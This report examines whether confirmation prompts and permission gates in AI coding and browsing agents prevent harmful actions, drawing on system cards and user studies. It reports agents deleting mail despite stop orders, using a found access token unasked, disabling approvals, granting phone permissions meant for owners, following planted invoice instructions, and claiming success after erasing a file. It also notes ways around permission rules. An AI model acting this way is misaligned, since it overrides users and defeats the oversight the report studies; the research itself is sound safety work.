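# Whether confirmation prompts change what AI agents do

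## What is a confirmation prompt, and what must happen for the answer to count?

A confirmation prompt is a request for a person's yes or no before an AI agent takes an action, such as running a command on the person's computer, sending an email, making a purchase or deleting a file. Ordinary software has shown such prompts for decades ("Delete permanently?"), but with an agent, the same language model may write the question and choose what to do after the person answers.

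Here, an agent is a language model that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools. The model only produces text, and the harness, the ordinary software around it, does everything else. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, describes a loop in which the harness passes the task to the model, performs the actions the model requests, reports the results back, and repeats until the task is finished. Each action the model requests is a tool call. Anthropic's *How tool use works* compares this arrangement to a contract in which the model outputs a structured request and other code runs the operation.

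### From "tidy this folder" to a deleted file

Suppose a person starts a coding agent in a folder of old reports and types "tidy this folder". The harness sends the request to the model along with a description of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call, probably a command that lists the files. Listing files changes nothing, and many harnesses allow it without confirmation. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a built-in set of read-only commands that normally run without a prompt. The harness runs the command and returns the file names to the model. The model's next reply contains another tool call, `rm -r drafts_2023`, which would delete a subfolder and everything in it.

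At this point the drafts are untouched. The deletion exists only as text in a reply, which Joshi calls "a request, not a decision". The harness now checks the call against its permission rules. In Claude Code, users can write deny, ask and allow rules. The harness checks them in that order and applies the first match, so a broad prohibition overrides a narrow exception. If no rule matches, the outcome depends on the session's permission mode. In Manual mode, the harness stops, displays the command with a short description, and prompts the user for approval. If the user approves, the harness runs `rm` and passes the output to the model, and the loop continues.

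### Three kinds of permission request

In Manual mode, the harness enforces the pause. It issues the prompt and does not run the tool call until the person approves. Anthropic offers the same mechanism to developers who build their own agents. Their program supplies a function that receives the proposed call, and execution stays paused, indefinitely if necessary, until the function returns an answer. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a variant in which the pause can continue even after the program stops running. The run records an interruption instead of executing the tool, the application approves or rejects the pending item, and the run resumes from its saved state.

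When the person answers no at an enforced gate, the harness does not run the command, so the drafts survive because no other program could delete them. In Claude Code, if the person adds a comment to the No, the model receives it as the reason for the denial and continues working. A No without a comment to a prompt from the main conversation ends the turn and returns control to the person. If the model requests the same deletion again despite the refusal, the harness treats the request as a new tool call and runs the same checks.

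That protection covers only a specific tool call, not other ways of reaching the same goal. Moving the drafts to a temporary directory is a different call, and so is running a Python script that deletes them. Even a small change in how a command is written can keep a rule from matching it. Anthropic warns that a rule against `git push`, which uploads code to a shared server, does not match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing.

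A question the model asks in conversation can look much the same to the person as an enforced gate. Suppose the model writes in the chat that it has found fourteen old drafts, asks whether to delete them, and ends its reply. No tool call is pending, so the harness waits for the next message, as it does after any reply. When the person types "no", the harness adds it to the conversation and sends that to the model. In the basic case, the software does nothing more with the answer. If the model then requests `rm -r drafts_2023` anyway, the harness checks its permission rules, which don't include the "no". If the session's mode allows deletions inside the folder, the drafts are deleted. An enforced gate may also cover the command, but then any protection comes from the gate, not from the answer in the chat. The model also doesn't have to wait for an answer, because a single reply can contain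 both the question and the tool call.

Claude Code also has a tool that lets the model put a multiple-choice question on the screen. The harness pauses until the person picks an option, but it only returns that option's label to the model, so choosing "leave them alone" doesn't block any later tool call.

The third arrangement is a standing instruction, which is a rule the person gives in advance, such as "confirm before deleting anything". The person may type it at the start or save it in a file such as CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code loads at the beginning of every conversation. The person gets a chance to refuse only if the model keeps to the rule throughout the task, identifies `rm -r` as covered by it, and requests confirmation. If the request is made in the chat, a refusal has the same force as any other chat message. Anthropic says that Claude treats such files as "context, not enforced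 configuration". For a block that holds whatever the model does, it directs users to a hook, which is the user's own code that the harness runs before a tool call and that can stop the call.

A rule typed in the chat can also be lost in a long conversation. Models can take in only a limited amount of text, so harnesses replace older messages with a summary, which may leave out the rule.

The same sentence can therefore be a request to the model or a rule that the harness enforces, depending on where it is stored. "Ask me before deleting" in a chat message depends on the model. An ask rule for `rm` in the settings file makes the harness prompt whether or not the model remembers the instruction. Product labels don't reliably show which of the two a person has. Claude Code's plan mode normally blocks edits until the person approves a plan, but according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*,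 the harness drops those blocks in any session where the user has made the prompt-skipping mode available. The model still has the instruction not to edit, but an edit it attempts will run. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, describe a similar problem in the Claude chatbot, where the "Needs approval" setting sometimes let the software approve an action, such as creating an email draft, without asking the user.

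### The choices in current coding agents

Claude Code's usual prompt for a shell command offers a plain yes, a yes that also stops future questions, sometimes a yes that switches the session to automatic review, and a no. The plain yes covers one tool call. For the command `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, "Yes, and don't ask again" saves a rule allowing that command followed by anything, and the rule applies to later sessions anywhere in the same code repository. One answer can therefore prevent hundreds of later prompts. For file edits, the same kind of approval lasts only until the session ends. According to Joshi, a grant for the exact command is safest but brings the most repeat questions, while a grant for a whole tool covers anything the tool can do. Joshi also insists that the harness keep these grants in a file the model cannot write, since otherwise the model could widen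 its own permissions.

With plan approval, the prompt comes earlier, before the model starts editing. The model explores and writes a plan, then the harness prompts the person to accept it or keep planning. Accepting also changes the permission mode. The person chooses whether to review each edit by hand or let the work proceed under automatic review. If they choose automatic review, accepting the plan may be the last routine confirmation of the session.

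In automatic review, a second model approves or blocks tool calls in the person's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced it as the starting mode for individual and team plans, so many users now see few prompts unless they choose another mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example similar to the untidy folder. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a code repository), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. Anthropic built the reviewer to block such a call, because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. The agent receives the refusal as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, the harness goes back to asking the person. The reviewer also treats limits stated in the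 chat as a reason to block, so a "no" given in conversation doesn't depend on the agent alone. However, it rereads those limits from the conversation each time, and Anthropic recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a hard guarantee.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes two controls on Codex, the company's coding agent. The sandbox limits what a command can technically reach, and the approval policy sets when the harness must ask for approval. Because these are separate, an agent can work inside a tight sandbox without asking at all, or it can ask about everything and have full access to the machine once someone says yes.

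For the drafts folder, assuming that it lies inside the agent's working directory and that no special rule mentions it, the common settings have these consequences:

| Setting | What happens to `rm -r drafts_2023` |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual | The harness asks the person |
| Claude Code, accept edits | The command runs without a question |
| Claude Code, auto | A reviewing model decides; its default rules tell it to block the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session |
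| Claude Code, don't ask | The harness refuses |
| Claude Code, bypass permissions | The command runs without a question |
| Codex, workspace sandbox, asks on request | The command runs, because it stays inside the workspace |
| Codex, workspace sandbox, asks about untrusted commands | The harness asks the person |
| Codex, workspace sandbox, never asks | The command runs; the sandbox still guards everything outside the workspace |

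"Don't ask" automatically denies every action that would otherwise require the person's confirmation, while "bypass permissions" automatically approves nearly all of them. The few exceptions include actions covered by an explicit ask rule and attempts to delete the home directory.

### Four conditions for preventing harm

Suppose `drafts_2023` holds the only copy of something the person needs. For a confirmation prompt to save it, the agent first has to ask before the command runs and while someone is there to answer. Under "accept edits", the agent never asks. When a timer starts an agent at night, Joshi points out, a request will wait forever because no one is there to answer it. Joshi would have the harness refuse the request immediately and tell the model that no one was present.

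The prompt must show what will happen if the user approves. The command `rm -r drafts_2023` names the folder it will delete but does not show that there is no backup. If the command takes the folder's name from a variable, the prompt may not even show which folder will be deleted. The description beside the command can mislead the user further, because the model often writes it, and "remove temporary files" sounds harmless even when the files are not temporary.

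Next, the person has to refuse the bad request. No software does this for them, and the harness treats a careless approval the same as a considered one.

Finally, a refusal has to be matched to the right request, and it has to keep blocking the action if the model tries another method. When several requests are open at once and the harness keeps only one slot for "the current question", an answer can be applied to a request the person never saw, so Joshi recommends a separate identifier for each. If the person refused `rm` but had earlier told the harness to stop asking about Python, the model can use a Python script to delete the same folder without another prompt.

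The action goes through if any of the four steps fails, so the chance of preventing it is the product of each step's chance of success, given that the earlier steps succeeded. An enforced gate guarantees that the question is asked for the calls its rules cover and that a refused call does not run. It does not control what the person understands or answers, or what the model tries next. With a conversational question, whether the question is asked and whether the answer holds both depend on the model's behaviour. With a standing instruction, the model must also remember the rule.

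### Does the answer matter, and does the prompt help?

People who ask whether confirmation prompts "work" may be asking about either of two effects. The answer effect is how much more often the action happens after a yes than after a no, all else equal. The prevention effect is how many harmful actions the prompt prevents, compared with having no prompt.

A large answer effect guarantees little about the prevention effect, and vice versa. If every yes runs the command and every no stops it for good, the answer effect is as large as it can be, but the prompt prevents nothing when the person approves everything. A prompt can also reduce harm without anyone refusing. For example, an agent that must ask before deleting files might move them to an archive folder instead. The prevention effect could in principle be negative, if people who trust the prompt to catch mistakes give the agent riskier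 work than they otherwise would.

The two questions also need different comparisons. To measure the answer effect, researchers hold the situation fixed and change only the reply. To measure the prevention effect, they must compare the whole arrangement, including the people who answer, with and without the prompt.

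## Does the agent ask before it acts?

The harness always asks for confirmation when an enforced gate covers a tool call. Many agents instead rely on the model to identify steps that need approval. For example, a shopping agent works by clicking in a web browser, and the harness can't easily tell a click that opens a product page from one that makes a payment. Developers of such agents train the model to ask for confirmation, then test how often it does.

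### Confirmation recall

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a safety report on the company's browsing agent, describes a model trained to ask the user before it finalizes anything that affects the outside world, such as a purchase or an email. OpenAI measured the agent's recall, which is the percentage of times it asked when it was supposed to. For example, if the agent was supposed to ask 200 times and did so 182 of those times, its recall would be 91%.

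ChatGPT agent scored 91.0%. Two versions of Operator, an earlier OpenAI browsing agent, scored 90.8% and 92.1%. On actions that OpenAI classed as critical, recall was 100.0% for payments and for changes to who can open or edit a document, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages.

OpenAI says the 91.0% is an underestimate because a large fraction of the failures were false negatives. That apparently means the agent had confirmed properly but the test marked it as failing. The card gives no corrected figure. If half the failures were grading errors, the true rate would be 95.5%.

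Recall also doesn't penalize needless questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%. OpenAI does treat over-asking as a fault in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, where it tracks "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" as a deceptive behavior (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026).

With GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI also changed where it keeps the rule about asking. Earlier training had built a single confirmation policy into the model. The new training taught the model to follow a policy written in the system message, the standing instructions that come before the conversation. Developers can adapt this policy to their products, but OpenAI sets the rules for high-risk actions. On a revised test, the model scored 1.00 for financial transactions, 1.00 for high-stakes communication and 0.94 for general confirmations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports 1.00, 0.98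 and 0.94 for the same categories. The rise from 91% on the earlier test to 94% on the revised one is not evidence of progress, because the tests differ and the older GPT-5.2 Thinking also scored 0.94 on the revised test.

If misses were independent, an agent with a score of 0.94 that took twenty such actions would ask before all of them only about 29% of the time.

### Counting bad outcomes instead of questions

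OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test that is closer to what users care about. OpenAI counted how often something happened that the user had not authorized, with and without the written confirmation policy in the model's instructions. The models worked in realistic email, messaging, sales and project-management software, on tasks with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely.

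| Model | All misaligned outcomes, without policy | With policy | Unauthorized transactions, without policy | With policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

For the three GPT-5.6 models, a page of instructions about when to ask prevented more than half of the bad outcomes. For Astra it prevented only about an eighth, and the rate of data leaks rose slightly, from 4.3% to 4.5%. Astra without the instructions also did better than any of the older models with them. Most of the improvement between generations therefore came from the model taking fewer bad actions even without the instructions, which left little for them to prevent.

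The comparison doesn't isolate the prevention effect, because the two conditions differ in the text the model reads. The totals don't separate harm that a user stopped by refusing from harm that never came up because the policy made the model more careful.

The table also gives reason to read the recall scores cautiously. GPT-5.5 had a perfect recall score for payments, yet GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, made unauthorized transactions at a rate of 7.4% with the policy in place. The models and tests differ, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. But a recall test includes only moments its designers marked as needing a question, and the workplace tasks were built to make such moments hard to recognize.

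Another part of the Astra card includes examples of the agent failing to recognize when it should ask. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Astra generate a new one with simulated tools. An automated monitor flagged 34 of the results (0.063%) as behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 73 results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

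In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra searched a running service's settings, found its secret access token, and used the token to read Slack messages as that service. The user had never mentioned credentials, and Astra did not ask before using the token. Unlike a payment, which has an obvious final click at which to stop and ask, this action was an intermediate step in a legitimate investigation.

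### The OpenClaw inbox

A model may also fail to ask because it no longer has the instruction to do so. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described on social media what happened when she let OpenClaw tidy her email. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and direct through chat messages.

Yue had first tried it on a small test inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she said so, and it complied. She then gave it the same kind of task on her real inbox, which was far larger. Partway through, the agent began deleting mail without asking. She sent messages from her phone telling it to stop, but the deletions continued, and she had to run to the computer to halt the program. (What agents do with a refusal is the subject of a later section.)

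Yue attributed the failure to context compaction, which replaces older messages with a summary when a conversation grows too long for the model. The model keeps no memory between replies, so the harness resends the whole conversation with every call, including the results of earlier tool calls. The text of the emails becomes part of the conversation, so a large inbox uses up the available space quickly.

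A summary written for this purpose focuses on the task. It might record that the user wants the inbox cleaned up, that the agent has reviewed 400 messages, and that 250 of them look disposable. If it leaves out "take no action until I say so", the next call to the model doesn't include that rule, and deleting the 250 messages looks like the natural next step. Yue's test inbox was too small to cause this, so she could not have found the problem however many times she repeated the trial.

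Her explanation fits the sequence of events but isn't proven by it. A longer task also gives a model more chances to break a rule that is still in its context.

An enforced gate doesn't have this weakness, because its rule is stored outside the conversation. Even if compaction removes everything the user typed, the first deletion will still trigger a confirmation prompt. OpenAI's confirmation policy is in the system message, which a harness normally resends with each call, so it should also survive compaction, but the model still has to follow it.

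A person or an agent can still switch a gate off. In another case OpenAI published from its simulation, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing code checks and merge the repairs. Without asking, Astra gave the helper access to every available action across its chat, code and task-tracking connections, turned off approval for individual actions, and scheduled it.

### Do agents ask when the user wants them to?

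OpenAI's tests use the developer's view of when an agent should ask a question. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents adjust to users' own views. In 74 web tasks, a language model played the user as a character such as a retired person or a manager with a deadline. This simulated user phrased the request in its own words and answered up to five of the agent's questions per task. Nine models each attempted every task for four such characters, and once more with the original wording. About half the tasks required actions on copies of real websites, such as ordering food, booking a stay or sending a job offer.

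On these action tasks, agents asked a question, mostly to confirm, in 78% of runs when the user wanted to review first, compared with 16% when the user had told them to act. So the models respond to how much control a person wants, at least when the person expresses it in the request and the task is short enough for the request to stay in context.

In the remaining 22% of runs, the agent may have gone ahead, or it may have respected the user's wish to review by preparing a draft and stopping without asking a question. In one task, a cost-conscious user wanted a fixed price before the agent sent an offer to a freelancer. The agent returned a draft offer of $1,800 and reported that it had sent nothing.

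The averages also combine models that asked before acting at very different rates. Across all action tasks with simulated characters, GPT-6 Astra asked in 53.5% of runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 49.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 6.4% and Grok 4.6 in 2.8%.

Li and colleagues then examined whether asking led to better results. For each model, they took the tasks on which it had asked in some runs but not in others, and compared average task completion, scored from 0 to 1, with and without a question. Comparing runs of the same task matters because agents ask more often on hard tasks, which would otherwise make asking look harmful. Runs with a question scored higher for four models and lower for five. The differences ranged from +0.164 for Kimi K3 to −0.500 for Grok 4.6, though the Grok figure comes from only five tasks. For the two models that asked most, the difference was close to zero (−0.021 for Astra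 and +0.018 for Opus 5.5).

Even with the task held constant, the comparison is flawed because the runs differ in which user is making the request. A user who wants to review first prompts more questions from the agent and is also more likely to end up with an unsent draft, which the automatic checker scores as a failure. To get around this, the researchers reran all the tasks with Astra, requiring it to ask at least one question before acting. Completion for the simulated characters went from 0.434 to 0.421, a change well within the margin of error. On action tasks in their original, complete wording, it fell from 0.583 to 0.472.

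The questions helped so little for two reasons. Of the 609 questions that the nine models asked in the main experiment, only 24% were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated. The simulated users were also unreliable, and 78% of their answers added details that were not in the task. In one case, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four characters answered 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, and all four runs failed, while the run without a question passed.

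The second problem may be smaller with real people, who know what they want. More important for confirmation prompts, the score measures whether the agent completed the original instruction. If a user sensibly cancels a proposed purchase, the checker records a failure. The experiment is evidence that questions don't make agents more capable, but it doesn't show whether they prevent harm.

### When the agent answers a prompt meant for the person

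An agent that operates a phone or a desktop also encounters prompts from other software. Android, for example, blocks an app from using the microphone until the phone's owner allows it. But an agent that controls the screen can press "Allow" itself, and Android will treat the tap as the owner's consent.

*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) measured how often this happens. Four models did 67 ordinary tasks in five Android apps, such as setting an alarm or joining a video meeting. At the third step, the researchers replaced the screen with a fake permission request. Each model did each task four times, with requests of different kinds, for 1,072 trials in all. One kind was necessary for the task, such as letting the clock app send notifications so that the alarm can alert the user. The others ranged from minor conveniences to sensitive and needless access, such as microphone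 access so that a clock app could offer voice commands. The right response to any unnecessary request was to deny it or leave it to the user. Three outside experts reviewed the classification and largely agreed with it.

The researchers then repeated the trials with an added instruction telling the model to identify the task, identify the permission, judge whether the permission was strictly necessary, and deny it if not.

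| Model | Necessary requests granted | Unnecessary requests granted | Necessary, with added instruction | Unnecessary, with added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 69.2% | 31.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 95.5% | 56.1% | 52.9% | 1.5% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 74.2% | 26.8% | 27.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5 | 67.6% | 25.6% | 16.2% | 0.0% |

Even the most cautious model granted a quarter of the requests it should have refused or passed on. The added instruction nearly eliminated those grants, but the models then refused most of the permissions their tasks needed. A milder reminder to check whether the task required the permission struck a better balance for Gemini and Qwen, though both still granted around a fifth of the unnecessary requests.

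The models' decisions also depended on which app appeared to be asking and what task was under way, which should have mattered less. During a calendar task, the models granted 26 of 32 requests that appeared to come from the calendar app. When the same request carried a music app's name, they granted none. In another comparison, the calendar app made the same request during a music task and a calendar task, asking for the user's contacts in order to share playlists. GPT-5 granted it in 0 of 12 trials during the music task and 7 of 14 during the calendar task, and the other three models shifted in the same direction.

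The pop-ups were artificial, and at least three of these models have newer versions, so current rates may differ, but the problem doesn't depend on the exact rates. A log of such a session would show a permission request from the phone and an answer every time, even though the owner may never have seen a request.

### What a high asking rate establishes

A recall near 100% on payments is useful because it means that, under conditions like those of the test, someone will almost certainly get a chance to object when an agent reaches a step its developer has identified as critical. A low recall would be enough to show that a conversational checkpoint doesn't work, because a person's judgment can't affect a step the agent takes without asking.

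A high rate of asking doesn't show that an agent is safe, even when its questions reach a person. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran Astra through simulated hacking exercises for the OpenAI card. Astra often tried to ask for permission (81%), but it sometimes went ahead (27%) after receiving only automated messages. Some benchmarks count asking as a success, so they would give such a run full marks. The rate also doesn't measure whether the reader can tell from the question what is about to happen, and the question protects nobody if they can't.

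## Can a person tell from the prompt what will happen?

A person can read every word of a confirmation prompt and still approve something harmful, because the prompt usually shows a command rather than its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two project folders in which a user asks a coding agent to clear out old build files and recompile the program. The agent requests `make clean && make` in both, so the user would see the same command. `make clean` runs whatever instructions the project stores under the name "clean" in a file called the Makefile. In one folder, those instructions delete `build/`, which holds only files the compiler can produce again, while in the other they delete the source code and the project's version history.

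A request to edit a file is easier to judge than a shell command because the tool call contains the new text. A shell command often just names other code to run, and approving the command approves everything that code does. Wu and colleagues gave automatic reviewers pairs of tasks with identical commands, one dangerous and one harmless. Reviewers that had only text tended to block both or allow both. Those reviewers were language models, but a person who sees only the command has no better evidence. A careful person could read the code the command runs, such as a Makefile, before answering the prompt. That is practical for one short script but less so for a chain of scripts that call one another, and a compiled program isn't readable.

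According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a person can press Ctrl+E at a supported Claude Code shell prompt to see an explanation of the command and its risk. This doesn't run the command, so the explanation is a prediction of its effects.

### Uninformative prompts in reports of damaged files

Prompts like these turn up in users' accounts of real losses. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where users file bug reports. The researchers found that the model contributed to the problem in 168 reports, the harness in 218, and the user's review of the agent's requests in 105, with many reports having more than one cause.

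Of the 105 reports involving user review, 80 involved automatic approval, 31 involved prompts that didn't tell the user enough, and a few involved both. For the automatic approval cases, the researchers describe users who had switched on a mode that runs everything without asking, because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. Better-written prompts would not have helped those users, who never saw any. Zhong and colleagues conclude that frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to such modes. That is plausible, but bug reports can't establish why people changed their settings.

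Some of the uninformative prompts showed very short commands. `python3 setup.py` looks like a routine installation step, but a user who approves it also approves every line of `setup.py`. Security researchers reported how an attacker could get GitHub's Copilot agent to run a malicious file of that name, which then sent system files to the attacker's server. The paper gives a similar hypothetical case with `cargo build`, which compiles a program written in Rust. If an attacker has tampered with an outside component the program uses, that component's build script can read the user's SSH key (a file that gives access to other computers) while the prompt shows only an ordinary build command.

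A long command can be just as hard to judge. One user asked Codex to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in a file one folder up. The prompt displayed a single line of shell script that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, made the replacement, and searched the file for the result. The user had to decode the line to find out that it would change only one word. The user could also choose to stop being asked about `sed -i`, which can edit other files in the same way.

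Some products have also shown people a prompt that misdescribed the action or appeared only after it.

The 105 reports are good evidence that uninformative prompts contribute to real problems, but poor evidence of how often they do. Only 158 of the 290 reports in the collection describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 point out a weakness without showing that it hurt anyone. People also have little reason to file a report when a prompt works, though the collection contains one such case, in which a user asked Copilot to move a file, Copilot proposed deleting the whole folder, and the permission prompt prevented the deletion.

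The user also cannot count on the agent to explain afterwards what an approved command did. In the incident and attack reports that recorded the agent's reaction, 68% of the agents carried on as though nothing had gone wrong. One agent erased a file and immediately afterwards claimed that no problems had occurred.

### What people check before they answer

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 about how they handle permission requests. Of the 107 who answered the survey's permission questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 33.6% said they skim. Some said they check particular parts, including the named file (31.8%) and the command or title (25.2%). These answers are self-reported and may overstate how carefully people read.

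Respondents also reported rules of thumb for how carefully to check a request. About three quarters (76.6%) look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 67.3% are less likely to approve a request that doesn't fit the task. Almost everyone (98.1%) was more willing to let an agent read something than change it.

These rules are sensible, but a person can apply them only if the text of the prompt shows what kind of action the agent is about to take. `make clean && make` deletes files, but it doesn't name them, and it fits a request to rebuild the program. Someone who slows down for deletions has to know already that this command deletes files. `python3 setup.py` might read, write, delete or send data, and its name doesn't show which.

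Practitioners seem partly aware of this. In the survey, 62.6% of respondents said they sometimes doubt that agents are doing what they claim, and one interviewee described approving an action and then watching the agent do something different from what they expected. Yet 73.0% of respondents also said they fully understood how their agents behave. In the interviews, people felt they understood what they could see, such as outputs and changed files, but were much less sure about the rest, which may explain that confidence.

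### The invoice example

Even when the prompt reveals exactly what the next step will do, a person can miss harm that depends on earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an accounting task.

A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the company's outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note containing instructions planted by an attacker. It follows them and copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, then asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

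A reviewer who judges each action on its own will approve this request, because nothing in it looks wrong. The user allowed the agent to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. The description is also accurate, because the file will go to the auditor. But the file contains information the user said not to send, which was added several steps earlier.

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen for such cases. A monitoring program records each tool call and tracks the source of every file's contents, without relying on the agent's own account of its actions. When the agent writes a new file, the monitor treats it as derived from everything that went into it, so `report.csv` stays linked to the raw invoice rows. The screen shows the user's original restriction, word for word, and the exact transfer awaiting approval. Just above the buttons,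 it shows that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that approving would send it to the auditor. The screen doesn't label this a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare this information with the restriction.

To test the screen, the researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. After two practice rounds, each person made 12 decisions, for 960 in total. The requests involved email, calendars, cloud documents and purchasing, and followed workflows of up to 12 steps. Half were harmful. In some of those, the harm was visible in the request itself, as with a transfer to a prohibited recipient, while in others it could be seen only from the history.

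| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension score | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Description plus the exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| All of that, plus the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
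| The same facts as with the log, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

People shown an ordinary short prompt approved more than half of the harmful requests, even though they were in a study about approving requests and had nothing else to do. Most of the improvement came from giving them more facts. They approved harmful requests 22.5 percentage points less often when they saw the full log than when they saw the short description.

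Some of that gain may not carry over to real use. The participants were reviewing other people's tasks, and the two simpler interfaces didn't show them the user's restriction. A real user wrote the restriction and may remember it. The log condition also added the restriction and the history together, so it's unclear which of them helped.

The comparison between the log and the consequence screen is cleaner because both contained the same facts. People approved 39 of 120 harmful requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the consequence screen. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, the researchers estimated a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The screen may help a good deal, or not at all. The researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.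 When the violation depended on a connection across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each interface.

Reviewers also refused more harmless requests with the consequence screen (14.2%) than with the short description (8.3%). The median decision took about twice as long, though it was still faster than with the log, and reviewers rated the work as considerably more demanding.

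How much those errors matter depends on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and reviewers behave as they did in the study. With the short description, they would let five or six harmful actions through and refuse about 80 harmless ones. With the consequence screen, they would let two or three through and refuse about 140. Stopping three more harmful actions could easily justify 60 more needless refusals if each of those actions would leak a client's records, but might not if the agent is tidying a test folder. Reviewers who almost never see a harmful request would probably be less alert than the study's volunteers. The next section looks at how many harmful actions people catch in ordinary coding sessions.

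The volunteers also saw consequence statements that were correct. In practice, the monitor would have to find the consequences itself, and the reviewer would never see any it missed. In a separate test on 120 scripted violations, it detected 107, missed seven, and reported that it lacked the evidence to decide on six. The researchers also let the monitor block actions without consulting anyone. For one small, older model, this cut the runs that ended in a harmful action from 52 to 6 of 120, while harmless tasks completed fell from 104 to 100. A monitor good enough to inform the reviewer may therefore also be good enough to stop many of the harmful actions without an approval screen.

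### When extra information makes people more confident but no more accurate

Information about what an agent has done can also reassure people without improving their judgment. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that works in a web browser and shows a running log of its steps. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

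In the first study, people easily missed errors in such a log. Participants had the agent work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the correct figure. In another task, the log stated that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart. The participant believed it, but the cart contained two.

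The researchers then tested different ways of summarizing the log by asking participants to judge whether finished answers were correct. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each design had its own set of questions, so some of the gap may be due to differences in difficulty. The participants' explanations are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable. A sensible plan can still include a step that the agent did badly, and a summary of the plan won't show the mistake.

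For the final study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full log and linked each requirement to the supporting text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the original, and half the answers in each set were wrong. Accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% with the old, a difference too small to mean much with so few people. Participants who correctly spotted an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it with the new interface, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The confidence interval for this difference only just excludes zero, so its size is very uncertain.

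The checklist may have contributed to the problem. Its green check marks were based on the agent's reasoning, so a requirement received one even when the agent wrongly concluded that it had met it. In the invoice study, the statements came from a record of actual tool calls, and people's confidence matched their accuracy better with the consequence screen than with any other interface. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that the source of the information explains the different results. For example, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested finished answers to factual questions, where a reviewer has time to investigate and approval triggers no action.

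Clarifying questions can have a similar effect. They did little to help agents complete the web tasks described earlier. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined how such questions affect the people who answer them. They gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with an AI assistant, such as choosing an apartment or arranging a group dinner. Half first answered two questions about their preferences, and the other half received a recommendation straight away. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement listed on the screen throughout.

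In one scenario, for example, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether the user wanted to install it themselves. It then recommended a lock that matched the user's preference for self-installation but would take two weeks to arrive, too late for the deadline.

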